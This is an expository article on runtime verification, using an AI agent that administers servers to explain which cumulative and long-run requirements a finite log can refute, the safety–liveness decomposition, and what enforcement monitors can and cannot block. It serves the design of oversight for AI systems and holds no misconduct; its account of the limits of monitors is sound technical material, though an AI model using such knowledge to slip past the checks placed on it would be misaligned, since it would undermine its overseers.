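# Which cumulative and long-run requirements on an AI system can a finite record refute?

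## Runs, finite records and what it means to refute a requirement

Many requirements on an AI system concern its behaviour over time rather than single actions. A company may accept an occasional mistake from an automated system but not a hundred, or it may tolerate breakdowns as long as each one ends. Checking such a requirement on a system in use relies on a record of what the system has done so far, which is always finite. Because the requirement usually also covers what the system will do later, the record can only sometimes settle whether the system meets it. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies how to check running systems against formal requirements, provides definitions that distinguish the cases a record can settle from those it cannot.

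Take an AI agent that administers a company's servers. It works in steps: it installs an update, changes a setting, restarts a machine. Each step either causes an incident, which costs 1, or does not, which costs 0. The log also notes after each step whether the company's online service is up or down. (An incident need not take the service down; deleting the wrong log file is an incident too.) The company sets three requirements:

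1. The agent causes at most 50 incidents in total.
2. In the long run, it causes at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps.
3. After every outage, the service comes back.

Suppose the log covers 200,000 steps and contains 51 incidents, and the service is down at the last entry. The agent has broken the cap of 50, and nothing it does later can change that. Its rate so far is about 0.26 incidents per 1,000 steps, well under the limit, but the limit applies to the long run and the rate could still rise. The outage does not refute the recovery requirement, because the service may be back one step later.

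### Runs, prefixes and requirements

A *run* is the whole infinite sequence of a system's observed steps. A *prefix* is the finite beginning of a run that someone has observed so far, such as the log of 200,000 steps. Infinitely many runs share that prefix, because the agent could go on in infinitely many ways.

A *requirement* (a "property" in the technical literature) is the set of acceptable runs. The cap, for instance, is the set of all runs with at most 50 incidents. Under this definition, a run either meets a requirement or fails it.

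The two requirements that involve counting use the cost $c_i$ of step $i$ and the *running total* $C_n = c_1 + \dots + c_n$ after $n$ steps. If the first five steps cost 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, then $C_5 = 2$. The cap requires that $C_n \le 50$ for every $n$. The rate requirement is that the average $C_n/n$ has a limit of at most 1/1,000 as $n$ grows without bound. The recovery requirement is that for every step after which the service is down, there is a later step after which it is up.

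We treat runs as endless, even though the company will surely retire the agent one day. In *Liveness*, the computer scientist Lamport grants that nothing runs forever but defends endless sequences as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of integers. If a system does stop, we can pretend that its final state repeats forever. For a retired server agent, the running total then stays where it was, and the service stays up or down as it was.

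A more pressing reason, in monitoring, is that a record usually ends before the system does. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes the behaviour as still infinite and only the observed part as finite. Some logics treat a finite record as a complete run. For the server agent, their verdict on the recovery requirement would depend on when someone pulled the log. They would count the requirement as violated if the log was pulled during an outage, and as satisfied if it was pulled a step later, after the service had returned.

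### Three verdicts

What can a prefix establish, then? Let $u$ be a prefix and $R$ a requirement.

- $u$ *refutes* $R$ if no continuation of $u$ belongs to $R$. In that case $u$ is a *bad prefix* for $R$.
- $u$ *confirms* $R$ if every continuation of $u$ belongs to $R$. In that case $u$ is a *good prefix* for $R$.
- If some continuations belong to $R$ and others do not, $R$ is *undecided* after $u$.

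Any log with 51 incidents is a bad prefix for the cap. Suppose the company also wants the agent to make a full backup at some point. A log that includes a full backup is a good prefix for this requirement, because the requirement is met whatever comes next.

The notions of good and bad prefix come from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) used them to build LTL3, a three-valued version of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for describing endless sequences with operators such as "always" and "eventually". LTL3 keeps this language but gives each finite prefix the value true, false or inconclusive, which correspond exactly to confirmed, refuted and undecided. The same definitions work for any set of runs, including those that LTL cannot express, such as the rate requirement.

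Bauer and colleagues illustrate the three answers with a known hazard in C++ programs. Parts of a program may start parallel threads before the program has finished setting up the resources those threads need. The requirement is that no thread starts until the set-up is complete. It becomes permanently false if a thread starts first, and permanently true if the set-up finishes first. Until either happens, a monitor can only answer "inconclusive".

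"Every continuation" in these definitions is meant literally. Under them, an agent that has worked for ten million steps without an incident could still cause one at every step from tomorrow on. This classical setting assumes that the observer sees everything that matters to the requirement and that the system is a complete black box, so any sequence of steps counts as possible (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes). Both assumptions can fail. If the log omits some incidents, even a broken cap may go unnoticed. If someone knows how the agent works, they can rule out many continuations, and a prefix that left a requirement undecided may then settle it.

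A verdict of refuted or confirmed is permanent. This follows from the definitions, because any continuation of a longer log also continues the shorter log it extends. If no continuation of the shorter log is acceptable, no continuation of the longer log is either. Bollig proves the same for an observer who sees only part of what happens. It also follows that every bad prefix contains a shortest bad prefix, so a violation that shows up in a record became irreparable at a definite step. For the cap, that is the step of the 51st incident.

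In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart turn this into two rules for designing a monitoring logic. *Impartiality* forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still overturn it. A logic with only two verdicts cannot obey this rule, because it must return true or false even when the outcome is still open. *Anticipation* requires the verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one, even if the event that the requirement describes is not yet complete. For example, a trial period might allow the server agent at most 10 incidents in its first 1,000 steps. An 11th incident at step 200 refutes the requirement with 800 steps still to go. If the agent has caused only 3 incidents by step 993, the requirement is already confirmed, because an incident in each of the 7 remaining steps would only bring the total to 10.

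The same paper splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If the log ends during an outage, the recovery requirement would be presumably false, and after the service returns it would be presumably true. An operator can use these answers to see whether anything is pending. But the two answers can alternate forever, so neither one refutes or confirms the requirement.

A *monitor* is a procedure that reads a run step by step and may output a verdict. The monitor for the cap counts incidents and outputs "refuted" when the count reaches 51. It can then stop, because nothing later in the run will change the result. As the term is used here, a monitor only detects, and whether to switch the agent off is a separate decision.

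### Observing a violation, observing compliance, proving compliance

A finite record can reveal a violation only if the requirement has bad prefixes, and compliance only if it has good ones. Someone can also try to prove compliance from a description of the system, which requires no record. People easily overlook these distinctions and wrongly conclude that an agent complies because its log shows no violation, or that nobody can know whether it complies because no log could show a violation.

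| Requirement | Can a log show a violation? | Can a log show compliance? | What description of the system would prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 incidents in total | Yes, at the 51st | No | A lock removes all the agent's access after the 50th incident |
| At most 1 incident per 1,000 steps in the long run | No | No | After each incident, the agent can only perform harmless read-only steps for the next 999 steps |
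| Service returns after every outage | No | No | A separate program restarts the service whenever it is down, and some restart always succeeds |
| A full backup at some point | No | Yes, once the agent has made it | A scheduler forces a backup at step 10,000 |

Each negative answer comes from continuing the log in a way that meets or breaks the requirement. No log confirms the cap, because 51 further incidents would break it. No log confirms or refutes the rate requirement, because an endless stretch of clean steps would bring any average down to 0, and an endless stretch of incidents would bring it up to 1. The same is true of the uptime requirement, because the service could stay up forever from the next step on, or down forever. No log refutes the backup requirement, because a missing backup can still come.

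The meaning of a monitor's silence therefore depends on the requirement. Suppose someone could watch the whole endless run, though no one can. If the cap's monitor stayed silent throughout, the agent would have met the cap, because every violation of the cap shows at some step. (The technical literature calls requirements with this feature *safety* requirements. A *liveness* requirement has no bad prefix at all.) The rate requirement's monitor would stay silent on every run, good or bad, so its silence would carry no information.

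Unlike the other columns of the table, the last one concerns the system and not one run of it. Lamport illustrates the distinction with a program that is supposed to terminate. Nobody can tell by watching that the program will never finish, but somebody who knows the algorithm may be able to infer it. Model checking, the standard automated method, needs a precise formal description of the system and examines all the runs that the description allows. Runtime verification examines the run that happens and can do without such a description, as Bauer and colleagues stress in their 2007 report. A bad prefix counts against the whole system, since one unacceptable run shows that not all its runs are acceptable, but a good prefix shows only that its own run is acceptable. An agent that makes its backup on one company's servers may never make it on another's.

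### Why the form of a requirement matters for AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that tests alone cannot give strong assurance, since testers may miss a serious failure, and that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the world model is, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in operation for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy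 backup system ready to take over.

They also note that they use "safety" in the broad sense usual in AI, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in the strict sense of formal methods. So any of the server agent's three requirements could serve as a safety specification in their scheme. Suppose the verifier has proved that the agent meets all three, and the world model then turns out to be wrong about, say, how often restarts succeed. If the agent then breaks the cap, the violation will appear in the log at the 51st incident, but if it breaks one of the other two requirements, no log will show that, however long the company keeps the agent running.

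According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, it is currently impractical to verify a whole pipeline containing a large language model in advance, and runtime verification supplies complementary assurance. Researchers already apply runtime verification to agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tests whether monitors can pick out harmful sequences of actions in recorded attacks. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language, with LTL interpreted over infinite sequences and a finite variant for finite plans. Over infinite sequences, even a short formula can express a requirement that no monitor can ever refute, such as "whenever the service is down, it is eventually up again."

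## Safety, liveness and the theorem that splits every requirement

A log can refute the cap on incidents but not the recovery requirement, and many requirements combine demands of both kinds. For example, the company might require that the agent never delete a backup and that it restore service after every outage. A log can show that the agent deleted a backup, but not that it will never restore service. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every requirement splits into a safety requirement, whose violations always show in some finite record, and a liveness requirement, which no finite record can refute.

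### Lamport's informal pair

Early work on proving programs correct dealt with programs that read an input, compute and stop. In 1967 Robert Floyd gave methods for proving that such a program gives a correct answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Lamport worked on programs in which several processes run side by side. Few of these programs should ever stop, so he had to generalise both of Floyd's ideas, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024).

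The generalisations appeared in Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. The liveness property is that the two never stop sending and receiving.

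*"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"* (Lamport, 1980) uses the words "good" and "bad", which are not in these first definitions. In that paper, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good must eventually happen. "Bad" here only means "forbidden", so a rule that the agent never restarts a machine on a Sunday is a safety requirement even if a Sunday restart would do no harm.

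The slogan is an unreliable test because the same requirement can often be phrased either way. For example, "the service comes back after every outage" sounds like a good thing that must happen, but it means the same as "no outage lasts forever", which sounds like a bad thing that must not happen.

### The two definitions

Write $\Omega$ for the set of all runs, $r|_n$ for the first $n$ steps of a run $r$, and $uw$ for the run that starts with the prefix $u$ and goes on with the endless sequence $w$. In this notation, Alpern and Schneider call $R$ a safety requirement if

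$$\text{for every } r \notin R \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that, for every } w,\; r|_n\,w \notin R.$$

In words, every run that breaks the requirement has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. They call $R$ a liveness requirement if

$$\text{for every } u \text{ there is a } w \text{ such that } uw \in R.$$

Whatever has happened so far, some way of going on still meets the requirement.

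No log can refute the recovery requirement, so it is a liveness property, even when worded as "no outage lasts forever". It is not a safety property, because a violation of safety must happen at some particular step, and an endless outage has no such step. A run can therefore break the requirement without ever having a bad prefix. The good thing required by a liveness property does not have to happen at a particular step, and may consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must make progress again and again.

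Lamport had already given a formal definition of safety in 1984, but it assumed that repeating a state a finite number of times never changes whether a run is acceptable. This assumption suits many programs but not the server agent, whose requirements count steps, so repeating a step that causes an incident raises the total. Alpern and Schneider's definition doesn't need the assumption, and the two definitions agree wherever the assumption holds.

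Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness could hardly be looser. If a requirement had even one bad prefix, that prefix would be a bad thing the requirement forbids, so the requirement would be partly about safety. They also considered two stricter definitions.

Under *absolute liveness*, some run must be acceptable, and every acceptable run must remain acceptable when any finite prefix is added before it. The agent's rate and recovery requirements meet this definition, since no finite beginning changes a long-run average or stops the service from coming back later. But "every support ticket is eventually closed" does not meet it, because a run with no tickets is acceptable but becomes unacceptable after a prefix that leaves a ticket open. Alpern and Schneider think such a requirement clearly belongs with liveness, so they reject this definition.

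*Uniform liveness* requires a single endless sequence that works after every prefix. Their counterexample is roughly a requirement that the agent eventually stop touching the database for good if its first step causes an incident, and eventually touch nothing else if it doesn't. Something has to happen eventually in both cases, but no single continuation suits both. They concede that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, because "good thing" has no exact meaning. In support of their own definition, they point out how simple it is in the language of topology.

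### The distance between runs

Topology describes sets in terms of closeness, so we need a distance between runs. If $r$ and $s$ are different runs that share exactly their first $k$ steps, let

$$d(r,s) = 2^{-k},$$

and let $d(r,r) = 0$. Two runs that agree for three steps and differ at the fourth are at distance $1/8$. All the runs that continue the company's log of 200,000 steps lie within $2^{-200000}$ of one another. Someone who has read $n$ steps therefore knows the run to within $2^{-n}$, and each further step halves this margin without ever bringing it to zero.

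The distance between two runs depends only on when they first differ, not on how much they differ afterwards. Suppose two agents produce the same long log, and after it ends one never causes another incident while the other causes one at every step. Their runs are extremely close, although their long-run averages are 0 and 1.

The *closure* of $R$, written $\bar R$, contains every run that $R$ approaches arbitrarily closely. A run $r$ belongs to it if, for every $n$, some run in $R$ has the same first $n$ steps as $r$. But this just means that no prefix of $r$ is bad, so

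$$\bar R = \{\, r \in \Omega : r \text{ has no bad prefix for } R \,\}.$$

Every run in $R$ belongs to $\bar R$, since a run that meets the requirement cannot have a bad prefix. The closure may also contain other runs. Suppose the requirement is that the agent makes a full backup at some point. A run with no backup breaks this requirement. Other runs can match it until their first backup, which comes at step 10 in one run, step 100 in the next, step 1,000 in the next, and so on. These runs get closer and closer to the run with no backup, so that run belongs to the closure.

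A set is *closed* if it equals its closure. For a requirement, this means that every run outside $R$ has a bad prefix, which is the definition of safety. The cap is a safety requirement. If a run has its 51st incident at step $n$, every run within $2^{-n}$ of it has the same 51 incidents and also breaks the cap, so the run is not in the closure.

A set is *dense* if its closure is the whole of $\Omega$. A requirement is therefore dense if no run has a bad prefix. Since every prefix begins some run, a dense requirement has no bad prefixes, which is the definition of liveness. The backup requirement is an example.

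Alpern and Schneider credit this description of safety and liveness to Gordon Plotkin. Amjad and colleagues reconstruct the same topology from good prefixes, show that the distance above produces it, and check their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Splitting a requirement

For any requirement $R$, let

$$S = \bar R \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = R \cup (\Omega \setminus \bar R).$$

A run meets $S$ exactly when it has no bad prefix. It meets $L$ exactly when it meets $R$ or has a bad prefix. The theorem is that $S$ is a safety requirement, $L$ is a liveness requirement, and a run meets $R$ exactly when it meets both $S$ and $L$.

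1. $S$ is safety. Suppose a run lies outside $\bar R$. Then it has a prefix $u$ that is bad for $R$. Every other run that begins with $u$ has the same bad prefix, so it lies outside $\bar R$ too. Hence $u$ is also a bad prefix for $\bar R$.
2. $L$ is liveness. Take any prefix $u$. If $u$ is not bad for $R$, some continuation belongs to $R$ and therefore to $L$. If $u$ is bad for $R$, every continuation lies outside $\bar R$ and therefore belongs to $L$. Either way, $u$ has an acceptable continuation.
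3. The two together give $R$. A run in both $S$ and $L$ lies in $\bar R$, so it can belong to $L$ only by belonging to $R$. Conversely, every run in $R$ belongs to $\bar R$ and to $L$.

The second half of $L$ accepts runs that have already gone wrong beyond repair. The full requirement still excludes these runs because $S$ rejects them. If $L$ rejected them as well, it would have bad prefixes and would not be a liveness requirement.

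The first step also shows that $R$ and $\bar R$ have the same bad prefixes. (A prefix that is bad for $\bar R$ is also bad for the smaller set $R$.) Monitors for $R$ and $\bar R$ can therefore detect the same violations at the same steps. $\bar R$ is the strictest safety requirement that $R$ implies. If every run refutes $R$, for example because $R$ contradicts itself, then $\bar R$ is empty. If $R$ is a liveness requirement, then $\bar R$ is $\Omega$, which excludes nothing.

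Only $\Omega$, the requirement that accepts every run, is both safety and liveness. If a safety requirement rejects a run, that run has a bad prefix, and a liveness requirement has no bad prefixes. Many requirements are neither. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) discusses an example due to Martin Rem, in which a sequence must begin with the letter a and also contain some other letter. A first letter b refutes this requirement, so it is not liveness. The sequence that repeats a forever violates it but has no bad prefix, so it is not safety. The requirement's closure is "the first letter is a".

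Manolios and Trefler also show that the theorem depends on very little of the topology. It holds in more abstract settings, including one where a system's behaviour is a branching tree of possible futures instead of a single sequence.

The proof defines the safety part but doesn't show how to compute it. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gives a mechanical method for the many requirements that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. Such an automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through marked states infinitely often. To get the safety part, the method deletes every state from which the machine can no longer reach a marked state, then marks all the states that remain. The new machine can reject a run only by getting stuck, which happens at a definite step.

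A machine for the recovery requirement needs two states, "up" and "down", with only "up" marked. It can reach "up" from either state, so the method deletes nothing and marks both states. The resulting machine accepts every run, as it should, because the safety part of a liveness requirement excludes no runs.

The split also affects how to prove that a system complies. Alpern and Schneider use their automata to show that proving a safety requirement takes only an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the cap, this could be "the total is at most 50, and the agent has no access once the total reaches 50". Proving a liveness requirement generally also takes a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of restart attempts left before the service is back.

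### Two unrefutable requirements can be refutable together

It would be natural to go through a list of requirements one at a time, set the liveness requirements aside as unrefutable, and monitor the rest. But this can miss violations. Alpern and Schneider prove a second theorem: as long as at least two different steps are possible, every requirement is also the intersection of two liveness requirements. For the cap, these could be:

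- The agent causes at most 50 incidents in total, or from some point on every step causes an incident.
- The agent causes at most 50 incidents in total, or from some point on no step causes an incident.

No log refutes either of them alone, because any log can be continued with endless incidents, which satisfies the first, or with endless clean steps, which satisfies the second. After the 51st incident, however, the agent can meet both only by eventually causing incidents at every step and also at none, which is impossible. So a log with 51 incidents refutes the pair. Plotkin was unhappy with the definition of liveness because two liveness requirements together need not form a liveness requirement. Any number of safety requirements together still form a safety requirement. Whether a log can refute a list of requirements therefore depends on the whole list taken as one requirement.

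### A worked split

Suppose the company replaces its rate limit with a stricter rule $R = W \cap A$. The window condition $W$ allows at most 3 incidents in any 1,000 consecutive steps, and the average condition $A$ allows a long-run average of at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps.

$W$ is a safety requirement. If incidents occur at steps 12,100, 12,450, 12,800 and 13,050, all four fall within 951 steps, and the log refutes $W$ at step 13,050. No log can refute $A$, the company's original rate limit, so $A$ is a liveness requirement.

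The safety part of $R$, $\bar R$, is contained in $W$, because every run in $R$ meets $W$ and $W$ is closed. To conclude that the two are equal, we still have to show that a run which meets $W$ never has a bad prefix for $R$.

Take any run $r$ in $W$, stop it after $n$ steps, and let every later step be clean. The long-run average of this new run is 0, so it meets $A$. To see that it also meets $W$, look at any 1,000 consecutive steps. If they all come before the cut, they are the same as in $r$ and contain at most 3 incidents. If they all come after it, they contain none. If they straddle the cut, their incidents all come from the part before it, and $r$ has at least as many in the same 1,000 steps, so again there are at most 3. The new run therefore meets both halves of the rule and shares its first $n$ steps with $r$. Since this works for every $n$, no prefix of $r$ is bad, and

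$$\bar R = W.$$

The window limit is all that observation can ever refute. Consider an agent that causes incidents at steps 100, 400 and 700 of every block of 1,000 steps. Any 1,000 consecutive steps contain exactly 3 incidents, so the agent meets $W$. Its long-run average is 3 per 1,000, three times what the rule allows. After ten million steps the log contains 30,000 incidents, where the permitted average would give 10,000, and it still does not refute the rule. (A window limit of 1 per 1,000 would have enforced the average as well.)

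The theorem gives $A \cup (\Omega \setminus W)$ as the liveness part, which is satisfied when either the long-run average is at most 1 per 1,000 or the agent breaks the window limit at some point. The company can use the simpler $A$ instead, because both sets have the same intersection with $W$. A requirement can therefore have more than one liveness part for the same safety part.

The argument relied on clean steps always being available and always helping. Without a condition like this, the closure can be smaller than the safety half as written. Suppose the company combined $W$ with the demand that stretches of 1,000 steps with at least 4 incidents keep occurring forever. This demand is liveness on its own, but no run can satisfy both it and $W$, so the combined rule is refuted before the agent takes a step.

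### Good things that a log can confirm

In ordinary speech, "something good happens" often describes an event that people can point to afterwards. Lamport's first example of liveness, a program terminating, is such an event. *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982) explains liveness as the program eventually entering a desirable state. One of its examples is that a message eventually reaches its destination, a requirement that is met once the message arrives.

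This suggests a different definition. A *guarantee* requirement is one where every acceptable run has a good prefix, so compliance always shows at some step. The runs that break a safety requirement form a guarantee requirement. Amjad and colleagues remark in a footnote that guarantee could be seen as an alternative way to formalise Lamport's informal idea of liveness, and that van Glabbeek, one of the three, used it that way in earlier work. The two definitions agree on only some requirements.

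| Requirement | Liveness in Alpern and Schneider's sense? | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| A full backup at some point | Yes | Yes |
| A full backup within the first 10,000 steps | No | Yes |
| A full backup at some point, and no incident before it | No | Yes |
| Service returns after every outage | Yes | No |
| At most 1 incident per 1,000 steps in the long run | Yes | No |

The third row has the form "p until q". Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classed such requirements as liveness in 1985, according to Alpern and Schneider, who disagree because an incident before the first backup is a bad thing that no later backup can undo. Their theorem splits the requirement into "no incident before the first backup", which is safety, and "a backup at some point", which is liveness.

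Lamport's own examples support Alpern and Schneider's definition. In the 1977 paper, the producer must never stop sending and the consumer must never stop receiving, and no finite record can confirm that. The general form of liveness in the 1980 paper is that whenever a program reaches a state in which something should happen, it eventually happens. This form covers the fourth row of the table, where each recovery is visible but another outage may always follow. In his retrospective, Lamport also credits Alpern and Schneider with making liveness rigorous.

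Another reason to prefer their definition is that the decomposition theorem fails if guarantee replaces liveness. Suppose the recovery requirement were the intersection of a safety requirement and a guarantee requirement. The safety requirement would have to accept every run that meets the recovery requirement. Since those runs are dense, it would have to accept all runs, so the recovery requirement would itself be a guarantee requirement. It is not, because the service can fail again after any log.

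## Caps on a running total

Of the server agent's three requirements, only the cap of 50 incidents is a safety requirement. The cap is easy to check because the number of incidents is a whole number that never falls. If a company instead measures harm in minutes of downtime or in money, or gives the agent credit for damage it repairs, whether a log can refute the cap depends on the exact wording.

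### Why a cap has bad prefixes

Let the cost $c_i$ of each step be any non-negative number, and let the cap be a fixed number $B$. Since no step has a negative cost, the running total never falls:

$$C_1 \le C_2 \le C_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose a run breaks the cap, and let $n$ be the first step with $C_n > B$. Every continuation of the first $n$ steps has the same $C_n$ and breaks the cap too, so those $n$ steps are a bad prefix. The cap is therefore a safety requirement for any non-negative costs, as it is for whole incidents.

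In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) assign a number to each run and ask which claims about that number a finite record can refute. If the number is the total for the whole run, the smallest total still possible after $n$ steps is $C_n$, which is the final total if every later step is clean. This lower bound rises towards the true total as the log grows, so if the true total exceeds $B$, some finite log refutes the claim that it is at most $B$. The same holds for other quantities that can only grow, such as their example of the longest time a system has taken to answer a request. For the server agent, a log can likewise refute "no outage lasts more than 60 steps".

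A log cannot confirm a cap on total incidents while further incidents remain possible, because it puts no upper bound on the final total. A cap of 50 is as undecided after ten million clean steps as it is after 50 incidents. The only difference is that breaking the cap would take 51 more incidents in the first case and one more in the second.

The monitor has to store only one number. For the server agent this is a counter from 0 to 51, which fits into six bits however long the log gets. Some safety requirements need far more memory. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. To check this, a monitor must store a sum that can grow without limit, whereas the counter for a cap can stop once it has passed $B$. (If costs can be arbitrarily small fractions, the counter needs more and more digits.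 A monitor that rounds every cost down to whole cents can miss a breach made up of many tiny costs.)

### Offsets

Suppose the agent earns a credit, a cost of −1, whenever it repairs a fault that somebody else left. The running total can now fall as well as rise, so "the running total never exceeds 50" and "the total ends up at most 50" are different requirements. They were equivalent when all costs were non-negative.

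"The running total never exceeds 50" is still a safety requirement. If the total is 51 after some step, the requirement has been violated, and no later credit changes that.

"The total ends up at most 50" means that $C_n$ settles at some value of at most 50. If credits are unlimited, no log can refute this. From a total of 5,000, for example, 4,950 credits followed by clean steps forever would leave the total at 50. The requirement is therefore a liveness requirement. No log can confirm it either, because more incidents may follow.

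A limit on the credits makes the requirement refutable again. If the agent can earn at most 10 credits over the whole run, the 61st incident refutes the requirement, because the total would be 51 even with all 10 credits. In general, if credits can total at most $K$, a log refutes the requirement once the costs alone exceed $B + K$.

### Strict limits

A requirement can also lose its bad prefixes if the limit is strict. Suppose the steps of a run cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After $n$ steps the running total is

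$$C_n = 1 - 2^{-n},$$

and the infinite total is exactly 1. The run therefore breaks the requirement "the infinite total is below 1". But it has no bad prefix, because if the agent caused no further cost after step $n$, the total would stay at $1 - 2^{-n}$. So the requirement is not a safety requirement. It is not a liveness requirement either, since a log with a total of 1 or more refutes it. By contrast, "the infinite total is at most 1" is an ordinary cap, so it is a safety requirement, and the run meets it.

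The safety part of the strict requirement, as the decomposition theorem defines it, is that the running total is below 1 after every step. The example run meets this because its running total approaches 1 without reaching it. A finite record can therefore show any violation of a strict limit on every running total, but not every violation of a strict limit on the infinite total.

The problem also requires costs that become arbitrarily small. If every non-zero cost is at least one cent, a finite total includes only finitely many non-zero costs, so the run reaches that total at some step. For incident counts, "fewer than 51" means the same as "at most 50". Boker and colleagues avoid the problem by defining refutability for claims of the form "at most $v$".

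### A total with no number

No finite log can refute or confirm the requirement that an agent's total harm be finite, because the total will stay finite if every later step is clean but could become infinite if incidents never stop.

A requirement that the total number of incidents be limited, with no figure named, is met if the total stays within some finite cap, however high. A log can refute any one of these caps but never all of them. For example, a log with 51 incidents refutes every cap up to 50 but no higher cap. So a log can refute a supplier's promise that harm will be "limited" only if the promise names a figure, which can be any size.

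The same problem arises if the company raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it. Each cap is refutable on its own, but if the company's actual claim is that it will eventually stop raising the cap, no log can show that it won't.

### What a cap costs on an endless run

If a run meets a cap of $B$, then after $n$ steps its average cost is

$$0 \le \frac{C_n}{n} \le \frac{B}{n},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With a cap of 50, the average can be at most 1 incident per 1,000 steps after 50,000 steps, and at most 0.005 per 1,000 after ten million. An agent that meets the cap therefore also meets the company's rate limit, and would meet any other positive limit on the long-run rate.

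The converse is false. Suppose the agent causes an incident at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number. After a million steps it has caused 1,000 incidents, or 1 per 1,000 steps, and after a hundred million steps the average is 0.1 per 1,000. The long-run average is zero, but the agent broke the cap of 50 at step 2,601.

A cap is therefore very demanding for a system that is supposed to keep working. If every useful action adds at least some fixed amount $c > 0$ to the total, the agent can perform at most $B/c$ of them. For example, if each update causes half a minute of downtime and the cap is 50 minutes, the agent can install 100 updates. After that it must stop installing them, however valuable the next one would be. An agent that steadily causes 1 incident per 2,000 steps stays well within the rate limit, but it breaks the cap of 50 incidents at around step 102,000.

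The agent could keep adding to the total forever without exceeding the cap only if the amounts it added shrank fast enough. Amounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Amounts of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any cap.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that must stay within a fixed spending limit. It does not apply in this form to a cap on the *expected* total. That cap is a claim about probabilities, so a single log with 51 incidents does not refute it.

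### A breach report comes after the harm

A monitor that only watches can report the 51st incident only after it has happened.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors by how they respond to a violation. Runtime verification only reports it. Runtime adaptation may let the violation happen and then act to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. Runtime enforcement places the monitor between the system and its surroundings, where it can change an action before the action takes effect. For the server agent, these monitors would respectively send an alert after the 51st incident, withdraw some of the agent's access after it, or refuse the command that would cause it.

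Schneider asked what a simple kind of enforcement can achieve. His monitors see each step just before the system takes it, and they either allow the step or stop the system for good. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems mostly work like this. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety requirements, for the following reasons:

1. The monitor sees only one run, so it must be possible to judge each run by itself. This excludes some rules about leaking information, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.
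2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the record would be unacceptable should the system halt now, the monitor must stop the system before it gets there, even if later steps might have put things right. So if it rejects a finite record, it also rejects every continuation.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Every rejected run therefore has a bad prefix, so the requirement is a safety requirement. A monitor of this kind could enforce the cap but not the recovery requirement, because if it stopped the agent during an outage, the agent could no longer restore the service.

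Schneider also pointed out that some safety requirements cannot be enforced by stopping the system. One example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A log can show that somebody waited too long, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after the system stops. If the limit is set in the system's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the system, although the user still doesn't get the resource.

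Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact condition. They divide actions into those the monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. Stopping the system can enforce a requirement exactly when:

- every violation already shows in a bad prefix that ends with an action the monitor can block,
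- a computer can decide which finite records still have an acceptable continuation, and
- the empty record, before the system has done anything, is acceptable.

One of their example rules forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can refuse the logins, even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because the passage of time completes the violation and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

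Whether a monitor can enforce the server agent's cap therefore depends on what counts as an incident. If the 51st incident would be a file deletion, the monitor can block the command. But if the company also counts disk failures, the 51st incident may be one that the monitor can observe but not prevent. A log that records 51 incidents refutes the cap, whichever kind they are.

### Monitors that hold actions back

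Besides stopping the system, a monitor can suppress or insert actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls monitors that can do this *edit automata*. It requires an enforcement monitor to be *sound*, meaning that whatever it lets through is acceptable, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves an acceptable run essentially unchanged.

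An edit automaton can make an action appear to have run, store it, and release it later. Suppose every configuration change must come with a backup. When the agent orders a change, the automaton holds it until the agent orders the backup, then releases both. If the agent never orders a backup, the change never takes effect.

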